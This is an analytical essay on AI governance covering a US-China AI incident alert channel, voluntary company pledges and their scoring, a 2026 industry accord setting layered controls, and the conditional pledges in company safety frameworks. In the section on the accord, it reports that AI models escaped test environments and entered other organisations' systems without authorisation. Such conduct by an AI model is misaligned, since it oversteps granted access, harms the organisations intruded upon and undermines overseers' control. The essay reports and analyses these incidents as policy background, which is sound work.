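Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese command network. China believes that 80% of such intrusions are accidents and 20% are attacks. If the United States alerts China to an accident, China believes the alert. We assume for now that attackers always stay silent. The table shows how China would interpret silence, and how often it would retaliate against an accident, depending on how certain it needs to be of an attack before it retaliates.

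| Duty to report | Accidents reported | Chance of attack, after silence | Mistaken retaliation if China acts above 15% | If it acts above 30% | If it acts above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0% | 20% | 80% of intrusions | None | None |
| Vague | 50% | 33% | 40% | 40% | None |
| Exact | 95% | 83% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A vague channel helps a nervous government, which would otherwise treat every intrusion as an attack. But at the middle level of caution, it is worse than no channel. Once China expects alerts after some accidents, silence looks more suspicious, even though half of all accidents still go unreported. An exact duty to send alerts makes silence very alarming, but it also makes silence after an accident rare. The remaining 4% would come from late or lost alerts, so the more exact the duty, the more important it is that someone is available to send them.

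The assumption that attackers stay silent is generous. An attacker would also want its victim to believe that the intrusion was an accident, so the alert fails Farrell and Rabin's test that only a truthful speaker would want to be believed. If every attacker also sent an alert, the chance of an attack after an alert under the exact duty would be 21%, almost the same as China's initial estimate. To be more informative, an alert would have to include something an attacker would not reveal, such as technical details that let the victim shut the intruder out. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Such details would be a natural candidate, though governments often consider an intruder's methods sensitive.

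The Cold War hotline partly supports leaving the trigger vague, because a working line may matter more than a definition of when to use it if both leaders want to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 that the hotline was for use "in time of emergency", but did not define an emergency. They were much more exact about the equipment, specifying teleprinters at each end, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Leaders used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

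The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971 and agreed to an automatic duty to warn. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, or of signs of interference with its missile warning systems. The duty applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so each side still had to use some judgement. A clause like the one on interference would be useful for AI because it requires the side that suffers the interference to report it. If an American model that nobody in Washington knew was loose attacked a Chinese network, China would raise the alarm, and the United States could investigate.

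Communication between Washington and Beijing has sometimes failed simply because one side would not take the call. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides already had telephone lines for such calls, so better equipment would not have helped. The September 2026 agreement does not oblige either side to answer. According to China's account, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but no date is set.

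Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, is quoted in ThePrint as saying that the talks would probably have limited outcomes, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said both governments were motivated to manage a cross-border crisis. That shared interest makes the channel more like a stag hunt than most AI agreements are, since neither side gains from a war it did not intend. But each has a reason to hide an incident that would embarrass it or reveal a capability.

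### What came of the November meeting

Public accounts make it doubtful that the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the two countries would share testing methods and create the alert channel at a dialogue in Shenzhen. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Neither the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor Bessent's remarks afterwards, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. The leaders' conversation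 might have been the exchange, or officials might have met without publicity.

According to Bessent, the meeting produced an agreement on military AI. The Chinese account is less definite. It says Xi urged the two countries to strengthen communication on AI risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which is one leader's proposal about AI in general and does not mention armed forces. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a third description, in which the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

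Bessent described the military agreement in three ways within one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules. Suppose a general launches an operation, and a drone then chooses and attacks a target by itself. That would break the first rule and might break the second, depending on what counts as major, but comply with the third.

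Even the broadest of the three leaves "involved" undefined. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each, but is still involved. The analyst, the aircrews and the boarding party were all involved in the operation against the Chinese ship. The reviewers were able to stop it because they had time to check the intelligence and the authority to call the operation off. An army that needs to act quickly would find it harder to accept a rule that required both that time and that authority.

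Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent maintained that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. But the US government had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met, so China, at least, had reason to wonder how far the agreement could be kept separate from that competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the officials who will answer the channel and decide which side calls first without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

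## Pledges companies have made to governments

AI companies have made more promises to governments than governments have made to one another, and outsiders have had longer to see the results. The first major set came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and label AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

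The first two signings covered different models. The July commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never caught up with GPT-4 might have had no obligations under them. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it covered a weaker company as soon as that company built a better model.

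### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the text. They used only material that each company had published itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described.

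The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Even the September group had 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects how well the earlier group's business practices already matched the commitments. Companies got credit for everything they did, including what they would have done without signing, so the scores do not measure the effect of the pledge.

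| Commitment | Average score | Some of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies without such models could score automatically; the eight with them averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 12 advanced safety research, but only 2 showed that they empowered their safety teams |
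| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 covered every danger on the list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the test for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least 10 scored zero |

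(The last average depends on the score for Palantir, which the paper reports inconsistently.)

### Did vague promises score lower?

Wang and colleagues cite the commitment on risks to society as the clearest example of vagueness. Companies that signed it "commit generally" to aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Their scores on it still averaged 55%, well above those for the far more concrete commitments to reward people who report flaws and to protect model weights.

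Generous scoring is part of the explanation. Because the wording gave them so little guidance, Wang and colleagues awarded points for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that combat child sexual exploitation, but a stricter reader could have given it zero because the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting such abuse there.

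The scores within this commitment also varied widely. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Wang and colleagues had to devise that test themselves, and more companies would have passed a looser one. A score on a vague item therefore depends heavily on how the scorer defines it.

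Vagueness made the scoring harder. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations, while two people awarding points by coin flip would have agreed on 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation. The scorers could meet and settle their differences, but two rival developers judging each other's compliance would have no such procedure.

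The low scores on concrete items probably have several causes. A company has a good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its weights, and some signatories largely don't develop models. Rewards for reporting flaws, however, work only if outsiders know about them, so a company that had such a scheme would want to advertise it. The 34% score is therefore better evidence that companies lack these schemes than the low score on weights is that their security is poor.

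All 16 companies received credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Linos and Pegram found a similar pattern in how authoritarian governments treated their human rights institutions.

### What public documents leave out

A zero in the study means that nobody found a document good enough to earn the point. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so a company might have done everything it promised and still scored badly. In the models where senders can withhold information but can't lie, a regulator treats silence as bad news. That inference is weak here, because a company might also say nothing to keep its security measures secret, or because it neglected its website.

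Companies' own accounts of their compliance also need checking. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its program for rewarding people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. The page helps readers see how Anthropic interprets its promises, but they still have to judge whether that interpretation is fair.

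Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and that governments tailor them to each kind of company. They also want companies to report publicly, for example six months after signing, on what they did and what they changed because of the pledge.

### A deadline in Paris

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, came closer to this standard. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral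 from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

In March 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed. Naver and Magic published theirs later in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI were among those that waited until the days before the summit or its opening day. The list did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

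The rush in February suggests the date made a difference. So does the contrast with the governments, which had stated only an "ambition" for the same summit and produced no thresholds. The companies had promised something anyone could look for on a website. It was also fairly easy to produce, since writing a framework is much easier than delaying a model.

xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, so the draft restricted nothing xAI was building at the time. xAI promised a revised version within three months but published it in August, about six months after the draft. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so a company could meet the deadline with a framework that required little of it.

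The vaguer parts of the Seoul commitments led to a dispute that nobody could settle. Companies had promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but set no deadline for publishing information about each model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and first published safety information for it roughly three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. If the text had defined a release and required a safety report on the same day, it would have been clear which side was right.

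### Four layers of control

The September 2026 accord followed a series of disclosures by AI companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had admitted to four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their tests. These disclosures explain why the accord mentions hacking by the models themselves, which the 2023 commitments covered only indirectly.

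On 29 September, Trump posted the two-page accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on Truth Social. According to the wording in Free Press Journal, the signatories believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then set out four layers of control.

The first layer is the internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment. The second is an internal team, which the company must "empower" to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any issues. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes any issues.

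The 2023 commitments were more specific than the new accord about dangers and methods. They mentioned models that copy themselves, programmes to detect disloyal insiders and prizes for people who report flaws. But they gave nobody the job of checking compliance, which Wang and colleagues considered their main design flaw. The new accord gives that job to the auditor and the directors, though it defines the controls they will check much less precisely.

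None of the four points requires a company to publish what the auditors find. The reports go to the directors, who can act on them but owe their duties to the company. In some companies, the directors may also have little power over the person in charge. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and could replace directors who insisted on an expensive delay. An unpublished report to another company's board gives a rival very little help in deciding whether it is safe to slow down.

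Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments and develop their own models. No Chinese company signed either. Huang said developers were "moving together as one", but a signatory that slowed down would still have to worry about at least two large American competitors and all of its Chinese ones.

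### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a breach. He did say that when people misuse frontier models, "we are going to nab them", and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, including by making false claims about their own conduct. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could pursue it without any new law on AI. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder. A company that breaks an exact public promise can therefore face existing penalties, even if the promise sets none.

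### What the December dates settled

The White House set up an AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed "official deadlines for four central goals of its nonbinding accord", according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the dates that evening. The first two columns below summarise the five dated promises that Stan lists.

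| Deadline | Promise | What outsiders could see | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team | Its size and budget, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether either party announces the contract | What the auditor may examine, when it must finish and who sees the result |
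| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself | How demanding the controls are, and how distant their dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them | How low the minimum can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check the company's compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting | What follows if the directors find a breach |

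Vague pledges can therefore quickly become more exact. The pledge to hire an auditor had no clear deadline in September, but from 1 January anyone who knows whether a company has hired one will be able to tell whether it is late. The companies had agreed in the accord to keep meeting to set standards, which gave the task force an opportunity to press for dates. In the earlier example about waiting for a better rule, such meetings would raise the chance that the parties replace a vague text.

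The improvement is mostly in the timing, though. A company now has to produce a roadmap and a set of standards, but the December promises don't specify how capable a model must be before the strictest controls apply, or what would make a company stop training it.

Because of the order of the deadlines, each company may also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The directors are due to review compliance by 31 January, the same day the standards are due. If a company uses all the time it has, its directors will be able to confirm that the standards exist but will have no record of whether anyone has followed them. They would learn much more from a second meeting in the summer, but the December promises do not include one.

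The roadmap may turn out to be the most useful of the five because outsiders can see whether a company has published one by the 31 December deadline. If the roadmap commits the company to a named control by a near date, outsiders will have another exact promise to check. But a roadmap that schedules "enhanced monitoring" for 2028 would also meet the deadline, without giving them an exact promise.

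### When any auditor will do

A company can keep its promise by hiring either a careful auditor or a careless one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for the accord to include rules for auditors, because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. The writer is an auditor and would benefit from such rules, but the concern follows from the promise's wording.

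Suppose half of all AI companies have controls that work, and these companies always pass an audit. A careful auditor catches 90% of the companies whose controls don't work, and a careless one catches 20%. If a company passes a careful audit, the chance that its controls work rises from 50% to 91%. If it passes a careless audit, the chance rises only to 56%. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer needed to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. If the developer treats working controls as a sign of restraint, only the careful audit would reassure it enough to hold back.

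If rivals can't tell which kind of auditor a company has hired, a company whose controls don't work will choose the careless one, which is probably also cheaper. A pass from an unknown auditor is then worth no more than 56%, even when the company has sound controls and paid for a careful audit. As far as its rivals are concerned, that company has wasted its money, and next year it may choose the cheaper firm too. A minimum standard for audits, or a duty to publish the auditor's name and methods, would help companies with sound controls.

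### A first step or a substitute for law

Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) similarly sees a path towards self-regulation and considers the framework "in many ways a positive step", but notes that other questions remain unanswered. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

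Earlier pledges give this view some support. Three months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, President Biden issued a binding order on much the same subject, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to do what companies mainly promised in Seoul, which was to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Companies that had already written a framework had less reason to fight the requirement.

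The argument that pledges displace law begins with the government's own statements about the accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger to the public.

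Rost compares six ways of governing AI and judges that voluntary commitments by AI laboratories have the weakest institutional design but are the one approach in operation for the most capable systems. A critic would conclude that something stronger should replace the commitments, while a defender would conclude that nothing else was available.

It is hard to show that the September accord stopped any particular law, because Congress was already at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was elusive and that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI. State legislatures have kept passing narrower laws, for example on chatbots. People harmed by AI can still sue, and OpenAI faces a class action in California over the hack of Hugging Face. So far the accord looks more like a reason politicians give for not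 legislating than the actual cause, though it could become a cause if public pressure for a law grew.

Whether a pledge is worth that risk depends on how much it changes what companies do. Suppose a law would produce 10 units of safety effort and has a 50% chance of passing without a pledge, so the expected effort is 5 units. A pledge that produces 4 units until a law replaces it is worth having if the chance of a law stays above 17%. If the pledge produces only 1 unit, the chance must stay above 44%, so even a modest loss of political momentum would leave the public worse off.

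## Company safety frameworks and the conditions written into them

The safety frameworks that AI companies promised in Seoul to publish are far more detailed than their pledges to governments. Most rely on if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. Holden Karnofsky explained the approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He was not neutral, since he had helped METR develop the idea, was married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

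### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky works through one example in detail. It has a capability threshold (he calls it a tripwire), a test, a required measure, and a fallback in case the measure isn't ready.

A model reaches the threshold if it could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky suggests that the model would have to give a college-educated novice with perhaps $50,000 and six months a greater than 10% chance of success.

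The ideal test would compare a group of such people who had the model with a group who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run it, because the volunteers would be making weapons, so developers use substitutes. Volunteers might do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or the model might answer questions about biology. These tasks are easier than the real one, so a model that fails them is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may not have reached it. A developer can allow for this by acting when the tests suggest the threshold is near.

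Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both may not release or keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as the warning signs appear.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same conditional promise to pause. Managers who see a 2% chance of ever needing to pause expect the promise to cost their company only 2% of what a pause would cost. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects the promise to restrain the company soon. The two sides differ only in their forecasts, unlike in constructive ambiguity, where they would read the words differently.

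Karnofsky worried that careful developers might comply while careless ones raced ahead. He suggested that early commitments could include "escape clauses" that would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the system was close to building more capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since included language about rivals in their frameworks.

### Three frameworks compared

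The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, with the 2025 texts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first row uses automated AI research as its example because all three cover it.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress speeds up "substantially" compared with the past |
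| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Promises delay only in certain situations involving rivals | No release at the "High" level; safeguards during development at "Critical" | The response may include a hold on release or development |
| What rivals can change | Whether the promise to delay applies | How strict the safeguards must be | Whether Google adopts some of the measures at all |

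Anthropic and OpenAI both attach numbers to this threshold, but it is still not easy to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of doubled progress. If more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic's staff must also find it plausible that automated research, rather than hiring or extra chips, caused much of the doubling.

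Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026. According to its log of updates, readers had noticed that the first wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the output per researcher. The second revision covered a case in which AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without the tools, but stays at ninefold with them. AI has then doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed because overall progress isn't accelerating. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

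This looks more like honest uncertainty than strategy, since a company trying to stay vague would be unlikely to keep publishing corrections. But uncertainty still leaves room for judgement, and the people making the judgement work for a company that loses money if they decide a model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

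Insiders have the final say at all three companies, though Anthropic adds some checks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's leaders or the trust decide whether such information is missing. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

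OpenAI has the firmest written fallback, but it has not decided what some of the required measures will be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that the new text "isn't much of a commitment", citing the question of how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI will set the standard for those safeguards itself. The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to "Critical" capabilities.

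Google DeepMind's wording has become looser. In 2024 it said that if a model reached a warning level too early, it would either "put on hold further deployment or development" or implement additional protocols, such as more precise warning tests. The 2025 text made a hold one possible part of the response.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added its condition in April 2025, writing that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's.

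The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, from a rival's model. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause, and it quoted a response from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

Parts of the clause are fairly exact. Outsiders can see a release or a public acknowledgement, whereas under Karnofsky's version they could only guess whether a rival had met the trigger of being "close to building" something. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are "comparable" and which increase in risk is "meaningful", and several small increases can add up. If five companies each accepted an extra 3% chance of a disaster, each could call its own increase minor, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14% if the risks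 were independent.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from starting a cycle of weakening safeguards, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can weaken theirs. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 2. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 3 and still keep its promise to be more protective than the fourth. Only the condition about overall risk could then stop them.

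### Anthropic's pledge to pause

As written in the main text, Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on what rivals did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level.

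On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety framework. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which measures would make the model safe.

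Critics replied that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on competitors, it could have said so plainly in the original policy. Defenders pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions contained language about relaxing safeguards if another developer went ahead without them. Both points are fair. These provisions were far less prominent than the pledge, so a rival or employee who relied on the summary would have wrongly thought the pledge was unconditional.

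Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same strong argument. It will then delay as needed to match or exceed their overall risk reduction.

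Neither promise covers the case where one serious competitor is close behind and its safeguards are either weak or of a quality Anthropic can't judge. Yet this is when the temptation to race is greatest. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in an April update it clarified that it remained free to do so. That freedom was never in doubt, so a rival learns nothing from the clarification about what Anthropic will do.

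Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with dated goals that it calls "not hard commitments". In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. The goal was precise and Anthropic met it early, but the company assessed the result itself. Rivals can learn from this that Anthropic is working on safety, but not whether it would stop a training run.

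### When "we will if they will" reassures

A conditional promise can give another developer a reason to hold back, which an unconditional one can't. In the single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. But suppose the rival promises to hold back if, and only if, it concludes that the developer is holding back, and suppose it keeps that promise. If the rival judged perfectly, the developer would get 4 by holding back and 2 by racing, since the rival would race too.

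Real rivals make mistakes, so let *h* be the chance that the rival correctly recognises restraint, and *m* the chance that it mistakes racing for restraint. On average, holding back then yields 4*h*, and racing yields 6*m* + 2(1 − *m*), or 2 + 4*m*. The conditional promise therefore works only if *h* − *m* is greater than one half. The table uses invented probabilities for four ways of wording the condition.

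| The rival holds back if | *h* | *m* | Average from holding back | Average from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor confirms a named safeguard | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| The developer's safeguards seem "comparable" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| It has "strong evidence" of restraint | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| It has no clear evidence of racing | 0.95 | 0.40 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Few developers that only pretend to be careful will meet a demanding standard of proof, but many that really are careful will also fail to meet it. Anthropic's second situation has this problem, and it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of four careful rivals had an independent 80% chance of producing such evidence, there would be a 41% chance that all four did. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. But it promises to publish evidence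 about its own safety, which could help others recognise its restraint.

Two companies that race by default, each waiting for strong evidence of the other's restraint, can keep racing indefinitely even if both would rather stop. If each instead holds back until it sees clear evidence that the other is racing, they start from restraint. OpenAI's clause is closer to this second kind, because its full requirements apply until it has confirmed a rival's careless release. But because the exception depends on a release, it doesn't cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally, which could go on for months and perhaps help build the next model.

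This assumes that the company keeps its conditional promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sees its rival hold back gains 2 by racing anyway. If the condition is vague, the company can claim that the rival's safeguards were not comparable.

Conditions that depend on the whole industry are the most fragile, because one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Companies could reduce this risk by specifying which rivals can trigger the condition, or by loosening safeguards only in proportion to what a rival has done. Under a proportional rule, a careless release by a small foreign developer might justify changing one safeguard against one danger, but not weakening all safeguards.

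### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies said that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that they did so after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the danger. The leaders agreed on the general aim but committed to much less.

| Leader | What he called for | What his own company would do |
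|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Common standards and limits on the pace of progress, first among democracies and then worldwide | Give outside evaluators "employee-like access" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress "slower than it otherwise could be" | Follow Anthropic on evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX's xAI | Rivals, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release | No separate step in his proposal |
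| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A US-led standards body (proposed in July) | Take part in talks about one |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defined pacing as taking "adequate time" to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. He said this did not mean halting training. Altman's version is even harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. A company that releases models every two months could say it would have released them every month without its safety work.

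Amodei ranked possible international deals by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still, and a general pause hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers without removing either side's deterrent, though missiles are easier to count.

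The promise about evaluators was exact enough for Anthropic to act on quickly. It had begun working with them by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress that would require frontier developers to admit such evaluators. It also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves, partly because nothing obliges the company to fix what they find. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, audits will remain "company-controlled".

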